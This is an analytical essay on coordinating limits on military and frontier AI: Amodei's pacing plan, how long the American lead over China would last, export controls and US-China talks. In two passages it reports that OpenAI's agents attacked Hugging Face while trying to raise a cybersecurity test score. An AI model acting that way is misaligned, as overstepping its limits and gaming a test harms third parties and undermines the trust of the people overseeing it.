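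In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other does, so both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Some limits on military AI might work like that. If a country promises that a human will approve every strike, its drones may be useless once the enemy jams the radio link, and an enemy that made no such promise has an advantage. A promise to test weapons properly is different, because an army gains nothing from a system that mistakes the army's own trucks for the enemy's. It has reason to keep that promise even if Russia never makes it.

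The A Coruña declaration (REAIM, 2026) consists almost entirely of promises like the second one. It invites governments to follow international law, test their systems, train the people who use them and keep records. It says that AI should support human judgement rather than replace it, but allows the degree of human involvement to vary with the circumstances. States are to share information "where consistent with national security". Little, if anything, in the declaration would slow down an army. The first premise of the objection is therefore close to false in this case, yet most of the states at the summit did not endorse the declaration at the time.

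Fear of helping an adversary can't be the only explanation. Several delegates said tension between the United States and Europe had made some countries hesitant to sign joint agreements. Yasmin Afina, a UN researcher who advised on the process, said some were uncomfortable because the text was more concrete than earlier ones. Newswav's *Fears of helping the enemy are blocking international agreements on AI* gives more weight to the fear of adversaries, but also argues that the United States and China encouraged others to hold back by refusing. If so, an outsider can weaken an agreement without gaining any military advantage from it, because smaller states don't want to sign alone.

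### A treaty without the major powers or a weaker text with them

The case for a treaty outside Geneva is that it would avoid the veto. In the Geneva talks, a state that opposes binding rules can keep agreeing to two more years of negotiation while it continues to develop the weapons. Brazil's ambassador complained at the conference that technology was moving faster than diplomacy, and some observers and former military officials think states should consider a process outside the convention. About 100 countries could then write the rules they want. Most of them would give up little, since it is easier to renounce a weapon one doesn't have, as in 1963. The mine ban suggests that such a treaty can lead members to destroy many weapons and can restrain some of the countries that stay out for a couple of decades.

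A weaker agreement on mines that includes the major powers did not restrain Russia in its war in Ukraine. The 1980 convention has a protocol that restricts mines without banning them, and the United States, Russia and China are all parties to it. Russia has nevertheless mined large parts of Ukraine.

On the other hand, a treaty without the United States, Russia and Israel would leave out some of the countries whose weapons cause the most concern. Even a modest rule, such as a duty to test a system before using it or to name the officer responsible for it, would do more good if it applied to them. Members who face one of these powers also wouldn't have to fight under stricter rules than their enemy. The five withdrawals suggest that such members will leave a ban if they come to think it endangers them.

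Gabelnick's point about drones makes this worry more serious. If drones now matter much more than mines, a broad ban on autonomous weapons would put a heavier burden on a country like Finland than the mine ban did. The stronger the case that drones have made mines obsolete, the harder it would be to keep Russia's neighbours in a treaty that restricts drones.

Yet weakening a text does not reliably persuade the major powers to join. REAIM's Seoul declaration, *Responsible AI in the Military Domain*, called for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. The A Coruña declaration dropped that point, but the United States and China still did not join. The United States also voted against a resolution whose main result was three days of informal talks. In Geneva, the United States and Russia accepted the new mandate for discussions, but neither has yet agreed to a new rule.

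Horowitz and Kahn, in *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation*, recommend that middle powers continue the REAIM summits and keep inviting the United States and China, without worrying about whether they take part. They warn that negotiators working on binding rules may lose touch with what armies are doing. They argue that armies want to learn how to use AI safely and effectively, and that countries can help each other do this whether or not the major powers join. This approach avoids the one-sided burden almost entirely, because the participants would be improving their own forces, but it also leaves every army free to build whatever it wants.

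If about 100 countries go ahead alone, they could reduce the burden by starting with a narrow ban. A weapon that its own operators cannot predict or control also endangers them, so members would lose little by giving it up even if Russia kept it. Weapons that target individual people would be harder to give up, because an army short of soldiers might find them useful for holding a front line. A state on Russia's border would find it harder still to accept restrictions on drones that attack tanks or aircraft if Russia did not accept them too.

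## A slowdown among democracies with China outside

Most members of the landmine ban had weaker armies than the powers outside it. The AI limit that Dario Amodei proposed in September 2026 would include the strongest developers. Its members would be democracies, above all the United States, and the main outsider would be China, which is some months behind. That lead would let members slow down for a while before China passed them. Whether that is long enough to be useful depends on the size of the lead and on how much of its progress China makes on its own.

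### Amodei's three steps

Amodei calls his idea pacing, which means slowing the growth of AI capabilities without stopping it. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because models were then too simple for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers. He believes researchers can learn far more from today's models, so "even an extra year or two" before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if developers spent that time on alignment (making AI systems reliably do what people intend).

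The plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each leading company gives outside evaluators, such as the nonprofit METR, continuing access much like an employee's. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains its models.
2. **Democratic coordination.** Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to how fast unchecked capabilities grow. Governments may have to grant exemptions from antitrust law first, according to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*
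3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify that the others comply.

The first step would hardly slow anyone down. Anthropic adopted it at once. The newsletter writer Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Sam Altman soon promised the same for OpenAI. Amodei notes in his second essay that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence recommended similar steps for the whole industry. President Trump's government has therefore backed outside checks while refusing to slow down.

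Critics doubt that the checks will be very effective. Amodei compares the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, replies that bank supervisors work only because serious government penalties back them. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, calls the commitment excellent but says that the companies are not giving evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets.

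The second step creates the one-sided burden, because it would slow companies in democracies but not Chinese ones. Since most of the leading companies are American, the United States could do much of this by passing a law, without a treaty. According to The Economist's *How to make AI safe—and free of America and China*, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, thinks the rest of the world would join the American system if America moved alone. Even if he is right about most countries, China has the most reason to refuse.

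### What a lead can buy

Amodei uses the one-sided burden objection to set a limit on how far democracies can slow down. In a passage quoted by Zilan Qian, a researcher at the institute GovAI, he writes that pacing within democracies is "limited by the lead that US companies have" over authoritarian regimes. In his view, Chinese projects will pull ahead if American companies slow by more than that. He had already told ChinaTalk in February 2025 that the argument about China jumping ahead if America slows itself down "is absolutely correct".

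A simple calculation shows what the rule allows. Suppose the parties lead the outsider by $L$ months. The outsider keeps its full pace, and the parties slow to a fraction $s$ of theirs. After $t$ months the outsider has made $t$ months of progress and the parties have made $st$, so the remaining lead is

$$L - (1-s)\,t.$$

It reaches zero when

$$t = \frac{L}{1-s}.$$

If the parties have a seven-month lead and slow to half their normal pace, the lead lasts 14 months. It would last 70 months if they slowed only to 90% of that pace, and seven months if they stopped altogether.

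With a seven-month lead, the parties can keep up a gentle slowdown for longer than a sharp one, but the total delay is seven months either way. At half pace, they make seven months of progress in 14 months, so they arrive seven months late. At 90% pace, they make 63 months of progress in 70 months and are again seven months late.

That is less than the year or two Amodei hopes for. On these figures, democracies that slow down without China can't get what he wants from the second step unless China slows too or the lead grows.

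### Anthropic's delay and pledges that depend on rivals

On 30 November 2026 Amodei published his second essay, which outlines an American law on frontier AI (summarised in Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*). The law would cover only the leading developers. They would have to assess the risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using it internally, and regulators could block a model that posed an unacceptable risk.

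Two of the five principles would slow development directly. One is the waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model may help build its successors. It is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system builds the next one without human involvement. The other would block the training or deployment of models past certain capability thresholds unless safety had improved to match. Amodei prefers such thresholds to a cap on compute, but he proposes no values for them, so nobody can yet work out how much they would shrink the lead. Setting them may also be hard. Nathan Lambert, who writes about AI research, argues in ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* that nobody can measure the frontier.

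Anthropic has started smaller versions of this on its own. It will wait 14 days before using a frontier-advancing model for research on making later models more capable, and it has delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the delay and that he would extend it if safety had not progressed enough by January. He called six weeks "substantial" because American companies are usually only a few months apart and seldom lead Chinese models by more than six to 12 months, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

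If postponing training by six weeks delayed progress by six weeks, it would use up a fifth of a seven-month lead. The real delay is probably far shorter, since Anthropic can keep improving the models it has, and Lifland's forecasting model gave a delay of a few days for dangerous capabilities. The American lead over China could shrink by even less, because it depends on whichever American company is in front. If Anthropic slows down and OpenAI doesn't, Anthropic mainly loses ground to OpenAI.

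Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, thinks the 14-day wait is far too short to matter. He had earlier compared Amodei to someone driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 km/h to 50. He now thinks 85 would have been fairer, and that the driver needs to stop. He supposes, for argument's sake, that six more generations of models stand between the start of recursive self-improvement and very dangerous capabilities. Six waits of 14 days would total 12 weeks. Six waits of 60 to 90 days would total 12 to 18 months, more than the measured American lead, but they would delay progress by that much only if all research stopped during each wait. People and older models would continue the research, and Lifland's estimate for the waiting period was about two months.

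A company that slows down alone worries about its competitors, just as a country worries about countries outside an agreement. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the companies' choice as a prisoner's dilemma. After OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test, Altman said that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" to give society time to prepare. Leo Gao, one of several OpenAI researchers who signed a petition for pacing, said that companies must coordinate to slow down for people to survive.

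One way to avoid a one-sided burden is a pledge that takes effect only when rivals make it too. The Tech Trenches blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* says that Anthropic's first pledge to slow down applied only if every rival did the same. It calls this "a pledge that never has to be kept", on the grounds that one of them never would. The 1996 nuclear test ban has the same weakness, because it cannot take effect until 44 named states ratify it, so a single holdout can keep it from binding anyone.

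The November delay drops that condition, but Anthropic decides when the delay ends. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside the company saw the original schedule or can check the new one. The company's share prospectus had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month" in October, as a risk to investors. A false statement there would carry legal penalties, so Tech Trenches believes the company postponed something, though the only evidence for the dates is the company's word.

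A conditional pledge protects a company from being left behind but may never take effect. An unconditional pledge will take effect, so a company has good reason to promise little. Amodei's proposed law would solve this problem among American companies by binding all of them, leaving only the problem of competition from China.

### How far behind China would be on its own

The simple calculation assumes that China's pace doesn't depend on America's. A ChinaTalk article disputed this in December 2026, comparing Chinese developers to a cyclist who saves effort by riding close behind the leader, where there is less wind. In AI, this drafting means learning and copying from the leader. One way to do it is distillation, in which a developer trains its model on another model's answers. Followers can also reuse methods that others have shown to work, steal secrets, or wait a few months until specialised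 training data gets cheaper.

The estimate of how much Chinese developers gain from drafting behind American ones starts from the lag Epoch AI measured, which averages about seven months. Epoch dates models by their public release, but American companies often use their best models internally for months before that, while Chinese companies tend to rush theirs out. ChinaTalk would therefore add another two months to the lag.

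The gap looks much bigger when measured by compute. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, estimates that the top American laboratories have about 16 times as much AI compute as the Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese rent abroad. Based on how capabilities have grown with compute, that should put the American laboratories about 13 months ahead. A 16-fold advantage is four doublings, so each doubling is worth a little over three months.

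IFP estimates that distillation recovers about 6.5 of those months. That is two doublings, which fits the claim in 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* that distillation is like giving Chinese companies four times as many chips. The evidence for the 6.5-month figure is scarce, though it includes DeepSeek's experiments in distilling its R1 model. Other estimates are in a similar range but vary a good deal. ChinaTalk suggests that drafting as a whole is worth somewhat more than distillation alone.

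Adding 6.5 months to the measured seven gives 13.5 months, the lag China would have if it relied on its own work. At half pace the lead would then last $13.5 / 0.5 = 27$ months. The table shows how many months each lead would last:

| Lead | At 90% of normal pace | At half pace | At a complete stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months, as measured | 70 | 14 | 7 |
| 9 months, allowing for unreleased models | 90 | 18 | 9 |
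| 13.5 months, without drafting | 135 | 27 | 13.5 |

A lead of 13.5 months buys 13.5 months of delay, which falls within the year or two that Amodei wants.

The 27-month estimate is probably too long. Chinese models are about seven months behind today, and their developers would keep everything they have already copied. If they could continue from there at full pace on their own, they would catch up in 14 months. The longer estimate assumes that they can't, because their own compute only supports models 13.5 months behind. In that case, they would trail the slowed American companies until their own work caught up. The true figure is probably between 14 and 27 months, because copied methods keep saving compute for years, but an old model's answers soon stop being useful to learn from.

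Another explanation of the small gap is that Chinese engineers get more out of each chip. If so, slowing the leader wouldn't remove that advantage, and the 14-month figure would stand. ChinaTalk finds this explanation unconvincing because laboratories with more compute can run more experiments, so there is little reason to expect those with less to discover better methods faster. Chinese laboratories have made some famous advances in efficiency, but American companies can use those too.

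### What would break the estimate

All these figures are based on a fixed American advantage in compute, but that advantage depends heavily on American exports. 80,000 Hours reports that about two-thirds of China's AI compute will come from American chips by the end of 2027. In 2026 Chinese companies bought more than a million Nvidia graphics cards that fell just under the export limits. Others get chips from smugglers, and many legally rent time in foreign data centres. In 2025 four Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives, planning to train a model on rented servers and fly home with it. If China doubled its compute, the United States would lose a little over three months of its lead at the rate above, which is at least twice the six weeks by which Anthropic delayed its training run.

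Theft could end the lead much faster. If Chinese spies copied the weights of the best American model, China would have that model at once, however carefully the Americans had spread their slowdown. Anthropic's six-week delay was partly meant to make such theft harder.

American companies are also trying to stop distillation, and success would slow China whether or not the United States slowed down. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that new safeguards have cut the data harvested from its models by 90% to 99%, but it expects attackers to find ways round them. Resellers in China offer access to Anthropic's model, Claude, through servers in other countries. ChinaTalk adds that companies can hide a model's reasoning but not the code it writes or the actions it takes on a customer's machine. China seems to have copied most in coding, where it is closest to the American frontier. AI systems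 also need coding skill to break into computers or help build their successors, so the average lag may overstate the American lead in the most dangerous area.

AI systems that speed up AI research could make the calculation wrong in either direction. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, in large part because of help from AI. For a company like that, slowing to half pace means going back to last year's pace. But if American companies kept their best models out of research while Chinese companies used theirs freely, China could speed up. If the outsider moves at $p$ times its old pace and the parties move at $s$ times theirs, a lead of $L$ months lasts $L/(p-s)$ months. With $p = 1.5$ and the parties at half pace, a seven-month lead lasts seven months and a 13.5-month lead lasts 13.5 months.

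### Limits on inputs and delayed releases

Two kinds of slowdown affect the democracies' lead over China very differently. The first limits what companies put into development, such as compute or the use of AI to automate research. The second lets companies develop models as usual but requires them to wait longer before release, so that they can test them.

A cut in compute shrinks the parties' lead, though by less than one might expect, as ChinaTalk points out. If American companies gave up half their compute, they would still have eight times as much as Chinese companies, which would give them a lead of a little under ten months before drafting. If drafting still closed half of that gap, China would be about five months behind, and if it closed 6.5 months, about three. The lead would then stay there as long as the Americans kept eight times the compute. A limit that froze American compute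 while China's kept growing would behave more like the simple calculation, and the lead would eventually disappear. A ban on using AI for research would also behave more like the simple calculation, because it would slow progress for as long as it lasted.

Delaying releases might leave the gap between the best American and Chinese models unchanged, or even widen it. If Chinese developers gain about six months by learning from American models, and American companies hold each model for an extra six months, Chinese developers lose about six months of new models to learn from. American companies would lose revenue, but ChinaTalk doubts that all of it would go to Chinese companies.

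This makes a release delay attractive to anyone who is mainly worried about China. It is weaker on safety, because capabilities keep growing inside the companies. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, and withholding a model from the public would not prevent accidents of that kind. A delay does help against misuse, and it gives other people time to fix vulnerabilities before criminals get the same tools.

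Anthropic has tried both limiting inputs, through the 14-day wait and the postponed training run, and delaying release, with its model Mythos. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei wrote in October that the company had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably given up much of a several-month lead.

### How large a lead would be enough?

The Trump administration fully accepts the objection. Trump refused to slow down and, according to ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, called the push for pacing a conspiracy. The White House's AI plan is titled "Winning the Race". David Sacks, Trump's former adviser on AI, has said that America is "only six to nine months ahead of China" and that every month counts.

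Sacks also pushed to loosen restrictions on Nvidia's sales abroad. 80,000 Hours finds this hard to reconcile with that remark, because anyone who thinks every month counts should want to stop China from getting American chips. Some officials may therefore apply the objection inconsistently, but it could still be correct.

Amodei writes that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger because Chinese projects would run the alignment risks that American companies are trying to prevent. Even if they avoided those risks, he argues, China could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but says the claim about military dominance is more asserted than shown. Building drones also takes minerals, factories and trained engineers, and the country with the best model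 might not be best at supplying any of these. Bauschard would take a specific gap seriously, such as a Chinese ability to attack American infrastructure in ways that American systems could neither detect nor repair. His argument weakens the third premise of the objection if the lead is small, but less so if it is large.

Others think the United States has room to slow down. Mowshowitz believes the American lead is larger than Amodei does, particularly because China, having caught up, would still have to push the frontier forward by itself. Wang and Bequelin, in *Las empresas de IA antiestadounidenses de Estados Unidos*, reply to those who say restrictions on American companies help China. They argue that liability and transparency rules make AI systems more trustworthy, so hospitals, schools and armies may adopt them faster. They also say the United States would lose any race to have the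 fewest safeguards, because China's political system is better suited to it. This is a good reply to people who oppose all regulation, but it doesn't work as a defense of pacing, which is meant to slow development whether or not customers trust the result.

Qian complains instead that nobody will say how large the lead has to be. On a visit to Washington, several people told her that America should first get further ahead and would then be more comfortable with pacing. When she asked how far ahead was far enough, none of them had a clear answer. She writes that, judging by their policies, the answer seems to be "the larger, the better".

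She thinks the trouble is mostly psychological. Measurements of general capability keep showing China behind, yet people point to some other Chinese strength that might make up for it:

- **Talent.** Some well-known researchers have gone back to China. But of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025.
- **Electricity.** China generates about twice as much as the United States, but industry uses nearly two-thirds of it, and power can't replace the advanced chips that China lacks.
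- **Data.** Chinese makes up only about 1.1% of web content. Companies also get more and more of their gains from the later stages of training, which need specialised data that Chinese laboratories still buy.

Qian warns that if Americans can always find another reason to feel threatened, "get ahead first" will become a permanent argument against regulating the speed of development.

The history of nuclear testing suggests that a country will sometimes accept limits its rivals don't if its lead feels large enough. The United States accepted the 1963 test ban without France and China partly because its arsenal was so far ahead of theirs. But officials could measure that lead by counting warheads. A lead of a few months in AI is less reassuring, so some of the anxiety Qian describes is reasonable.

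The calculation partly answers her question. If the parties want a delay of 12 months and the outsider won't slow down, they need a lead of 12 months plus whatever margin they want left at the end. A government that named the delay and the margin in advance could later show that its lead was large enough to begin, which would be impossible if it had said only that the lead should grow.

### Export controls and the fear of provoking China

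Amodei would use export controls to keep the democracies' lead "as large as possible", so that they have room to slow down. In 2025 he presented this as a way to exercise restraint and stay ahead. According to Quartz, he wrote in January 2026 that America "should absolutely not be selling chips" to the Chinese Communist Party. His November essay supports three bills in Congress, which Mowshowitz lists as Match, AI Overwatch and Chip Security. It also calls for limits on China's remote access to data centres, which would address the renting.

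Anthropic has claimed that closing the loopholes on chips and distillation could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. If so, democracies could get the year or two of delay that Amodei wants even if China doesn't cooperate. But Anthropic would benefit commercially from weaker Chinese competitors, and the forecast holds only if enforcement works much better than it has so far.

There is evidence that enforcement can work. The United States and the Netherlands have blocked sales of the most advanced chipmaking machines to China since 2019, and the United States now produces about 50 times as much AI computing power as China. Malaysia began to require export permits when the United States threatened to restrict shipments there, and Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80%. 80,000 Hours also notes that American buyers are short of chips, so chipmakers have other customers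 for chips that don't go to China.

The main objection is that controls may cause the conflict they are meant to prevent. Bauschard argues that a very large American lead could make China think its chance to act was running out. He cites a 2025 FP Analytics report warning that China's leaders might move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI projects if they thought American companies were close to AI of human-level generality. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticises the contest between democracies and autocracies. It says that a government can oppress its own people without threatening other countries.

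Trade may also restrain China. In *How To Manage Tech Competition with China*, Michael McFaul supports selective limits on technology that threatens American security but opposes a complete break, because China would have less to lose by invading Taiwan if it no longer needed the American economy. Two-thirds of China's AI compute comes from American chips, which gives it a similar reason to avoid a war that would end the supply.

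It is hard to tell how much the controls drive the race. After the United States approved sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China in January 2026, Beijing told its AI companies to hold off buying it, to protect its own chip industry. China therefore seems to want independence from American chips even when it can buy them, and lifting the controls would probably not end the race. The fear of a closing window is more serious, because it depends on how close Chinese leaders think America is to a decisive advantage. They would probably worry less if the United States kept its controls but visibly slowed its own companies than if it kept its controls and raced.

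They would first have to believe in the slowdown. Alberto reports that Global Times described Amodei's September proposal as an attempt to hold back China's AI development and preserve American dominance. Amodei's second and third steps also conflict, because the second works best with the largest possible lead, while the third calls for China to cooperate with the country that is keeping it behind. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, expects China to refuse any pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place.

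## A US–China agreement with every other developer outside

If China accepted the same limit as the United States, the developers still outside the agreement would be far weaker than either member. That would remove much of the one-sided burden in Amodei's plan. But China would have to slow down while it was behind, and it may see that as a one-sided burden on China.

### What the two governments have agreed so far

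In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. Biden's government had opened formal talks on AI the year before, but Beijing sent diplomats without technical training, which the R Street Institute says greatly limited the substance of the talks. Before Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, the two governments were considering a new dialogue, with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent leading the US side.

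Wallstreetcn reported that Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng held the first session in September, during trade talks in New York. Later that month, at the end of Xi's state visit to Washington, both governments announced a continuing dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints the two statements side by side. They are nearly identical, except that the American statement uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, for AI.

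The channel still needs much work. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told Voice of America, the US government's broadcaster, that each government would first have to make its own large AI companies report serious incidents. The two would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one notifies the other. He thinks a likely trigger is an AI agent that breaks into websites in either country. The victim could mistake such an accident for an attack. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, writes that it is unclear how either government would now reassure the other in such a case.

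Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump told NBC that they wanted "at least minimum guardrails" but "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The next day he promised "some joint guardrails, the two of us", as quoted in KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). Yet Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA* reported that on the day he met Xi, Trump also said he would not allow any "globalist" regulation to stifle AI.

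Bessent was more specific, saying both leaders agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The Chinese account says only that AI should always remain under human control and does not mention limits on military systems. The US has not explained whether a commander would have to approve each strike or only the operation as a whole. Neither government has said how it would check that the other complies, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

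Taiwan's United Daily News reported that the next session of the dialogue was due on 27 November. Neither government seems to have announced a result by early December.

None of these arrangements limits AI development, so no company in either country has to train a smaller model or delay training one. The incident channel is used after something has gone wrong, and the dialogue is an exchange of views. The two understandings about human control restrict how armies use AI, but the burden is probably small. The objection about one-sided burdens therefore barely applies yet.

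Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks an arms control treaty for AI is "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, suspects that September's modest results were close to the limit of what the two countries can agree on. He points out that the United States is ahead, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up.

### How soon an outsider could catch up

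Suppose the two governments went much further and froze their best models at today's level. The outsiders would include developers in Europe, Britain, the Gulf, Japan, South Korea and Canada, as well as anyone who builds on openly released models. How long would they need to catch up?

An outsider with $1/R$ of the leaders' compute has to make up $\log_2 R$ doublings. If each doubling takes $m$ months, it catches up after

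$$t = m \log_2 R.$$

If the outsider can't get more chips, it has to rely on better methods, and each doubling takes about eight months, as in Carlsmith's calculation. If its chips and methods both improve as fast as those of the American laboratories have, each doubling takes only about three and a quarter months, the rate implied by the Institute for Progress figures in the previous section.

| Outsider's share of the leaders' compute | Catches up with no more chips | Catches up at the recent American pace |
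|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 27 months | 11 months |
| One thirtieth | 39 months | 16 months |
| One hundredth | 53 months | 22 months |
| One thousandth | 80 months | 32 months |

These shares are illustrative, and the rows don't represent particular countries. The Emirati estimate that its institute's model is six months behind would put the institute closer to the leaders than any row. But at the faster rate, a developer only six months behind should have more than a quarter of the leaders' compute. The Emirates are unlikely to have that much, since Chinese laboratories have only about a sixteenth. If the estimate is right, the institute has probably stayed close largely by drafting, which would stop helping it once the leaders stopped advancing.

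Europe seems less of a threat. John Gong, an economist in Beijing, says Europe matters for AI governance but is not a main developer of the most advanced systems, which need more capital, engineers and energy than it can now supply. Elbalad News, an Egyptian site, relayed his remarks from the South China Morning Post.

Which column applies depends mostly on chips. The United States and China would be able to slow outside developers by restricting their access to chips, a kind of power that Washington and Moscow lacked when China built up its missiles outside the INF Treaty. Most developers outside China train on American chips. In November the United States began to require licences for shipping advanced AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, with an exemption for companies based in America, according to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. The aim was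 to stop Chinese companies from renting those chips, but Washington could use the same kind of rule to slow a developer in any of these countries.

America would want China's help in withholding chips from developers outside the agreement. Bessent thinks Chinese chipmakers are "probably many years behind", but over a long freeze they could become good enough to supply anyone America refused. As a party to the agreement, China could agree not to sell to those developers, so including it would have a benefit beyond removing the strongest rival.

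Three things could make outsiders faster than the table suggests:

- **People and money could move.** Researchers who want to keep building stronger models could leave a frozen laboratory in San Francisco for one in Abu Dhabi or Paris. They would take methods with them that outsiders don't have.
- **Companies cross borders.** Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London but belongs to an American company. A limit on training inside the United States might let Google continue in Britain, whereas a limit on American companies would not. Trump said in November that he would not let American companies build data centres abroad, which would close part of this gap if he meant it literally.
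- **Open models give everyone a head start.** DeepSeek, for example, publishes the weights of its models, and no treaty can recall files that people have already downloaded. A country with a thousandth of the compute wouldn't need to start from nothing. It would still have to train its own successor if the two leaders stopped publishing better ones.

On these figures, a freeze of six months or a year would carry little risk from outsiders unless the Emirati claim is accurate and drafting does not explain the result. A five-year freeze would be much riskier. Lifland thinks reducing the danger properly would take many years, and during that time the United States and China would have to bring other developers into the agreement or keep chips from them.

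### Talking and signing nothing

The week before the Beijing summit, R Street, a free-market think tank in Washington, argued against a binding agreement. It welcomes talks and wants the two governments to set up crisis channels, compare their concerns and work towards a consensus on military AI. But it opposes any commitment that limits American development, and it fears that useful talks will gradually turn into a treaty that burdens whichever side honours it.

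Besides Japan's exit from the naval treaties, R Street cites the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972. The Soviet Union signed the ban and immediately began a secret programme that became one of the largest in history. South Africa and Iraq also had secret programmes. R Street considers these secret programmes worse than Japan's exit, because the countries that complied did not know they had fallen behind.

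Japan left and the Soviet Union cheated, so neither case involves a country that never joined. R Street mentions outsiders only near the end, where it warns that "other nations" could catch up with or overtake the United States if it limits its own companies. A treaty that bound China would cover the most important of those nations. The argument is therefore mainly about whether China would comply.

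There are good replies to the Soviet example. The convention has no inspectors, so the example shows what can happen under a ban that nobody checks. The INF Treaty had inspectors, and both sides destroyed the missiles they had declared. The Soviet programme was a grave danger, but the United States had renounced biological weapons in 1969, three years before the convention, so the treaty was not what left it without them.

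R Street would answer that AI is closer to biology than to missiles, because it believes a research programme that complies with a treaty looks the same as one that breaks it. That is probably true of a few researchers working on a better method, but much less true of a training run that fills a large data centre. The strength of the argument therefore depends on what the treaty limits and what inspectors can measure.

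R Street also says little about what happens without an agreement. It considers how much ground America could lose to a cheater, but not the danger of an unrestricted race. How much cheating a government can tolerate depends on how large it thinks that danger is.

Events have supported R Street's objection to finance officials leading the talks. R Street said that the Treasury should not set technical norms for AI, and warned that finance officials might agree to something because it looked good at a summit. Bessent and He Lifeng led the first session, and China's commerce ministry said that the follow-up would stay within the trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Two months later, Trump announced guardrails that nobody had defined.

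### Why China might refuse

Writing in Lawfare in October 2026, Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib predicted that China would reject any pacing deal that puts it "permanently in second place". This differs from the usual objection about one-sided burdens because the country that gains, the United States, is also a member. China could think the terms unfair even if both countries complied fully and no outsider ever caught up.

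Whether it would be right depends on what "the same limit" means. Suppose both countries slow to half their normal pace. China is about seven months behind, so it would then need 14 months to reach America's current level. The gap in capability would stay the same, but the time lag would double.

Suppose instead that both countries accept a ceiling. The United States reaches it first and stops, then loses its lead when China reaches it some months later. A ceiling favors the follower, while a shared slowdown favors the leader, so each government can call the version it prefers equal treatment.

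In the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty, Japan accepted a limit of three tons of capital ships for every five allowed to the United States, and 12 years later it gave notice that it would leave. China would have a similar reason to leave a deal that kept it behind the United States, and a government that expects to leave may prefer not to sign.

Chinese officials have so far complained more about American export controls than about pacing. On 1 December the commerce ministry said that American limits on chips and on computing power rented abroad were meant to suppress China's AI development, according to The Business Times' *China rejects US business-risk warning, says curbs hurt firms*. WPXI's *China pushes back after US warns of growing risks for American firms* reported that Beijing had also called the November rules "economic coercion". From this point of view, a pacing deal would burden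 China more, because both countries would slow their laboratories but only China's would also face American restrictions on chips.

But they haven't ruled out cooperation. China called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026). In Shenzhen, Xi asked for closer coordination against safety risks. He Weiwen, of the Center for China and Globalization in Beijing, said the United States should now take concrete steps to undo the harm its new chip rules had done to relations (quoted in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026). These statements suggest that the chip controls would come up early in any negotiation, but they don't settle whether China would accept a limit on development.

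### Using the threat of throttling

Goldstein and Salib argue that the United States should be ready to use "the threat of throttling" to get a mutual deal. A threat can work where a request fails because it makes refusing worse. A deal that leaves China in second place looks like a poor offer if China can refuse it and keep catching up. But if the United States responds to a refusal by cutting back the chips and computing power on which China depends, China may no longer expect to catch up anyway.

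A small model, using the same terms as the earlier one, shows when this would work. Let China value being level or ahead at 1 and being second at $v$. Let $q$ be its chance of catching up without a deal, and let $r_0$ and $r_1$ be the risk of catastrophe without and with one. China accepts a deal that keeps it second if

$$(1-r_1)\,v > (1-r_0)\,[\,q+(1-q)\,v\,].$$

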